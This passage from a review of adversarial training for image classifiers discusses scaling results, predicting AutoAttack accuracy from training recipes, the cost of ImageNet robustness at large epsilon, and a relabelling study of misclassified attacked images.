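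Published scaling results help small laboratories more than the records do. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute as the previous record run to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million. The smaller network gained about a point under AutoAttack because it trained on more images. Debenedetti and colleagues trained a model to predict AutoAttack accuracy from a recipe's settings, and its predictions were good for recipes it hadn't seen. Those recipes came from the same 320 runs, so the model may fail on new kinds of method, but for recipes like those it could let a small group skip many runs.

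Adversarial training with limited hardware has progressed least for ImageNet at large ε. The published runs at ε = 16/255 still took thousands of GPU-hours, and the fast one-step methods are least reliable in this setting.

Some useful work needs hardly any training compute. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked test images that their record model got wrong. They concluded that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. Excluding those images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three team members are a small and probably biased sample, and the result may differ on other datasets. But anyone with a web page and some volunteers could repeat the study if the laboratory that trained the model releases its weights or the attacked images.
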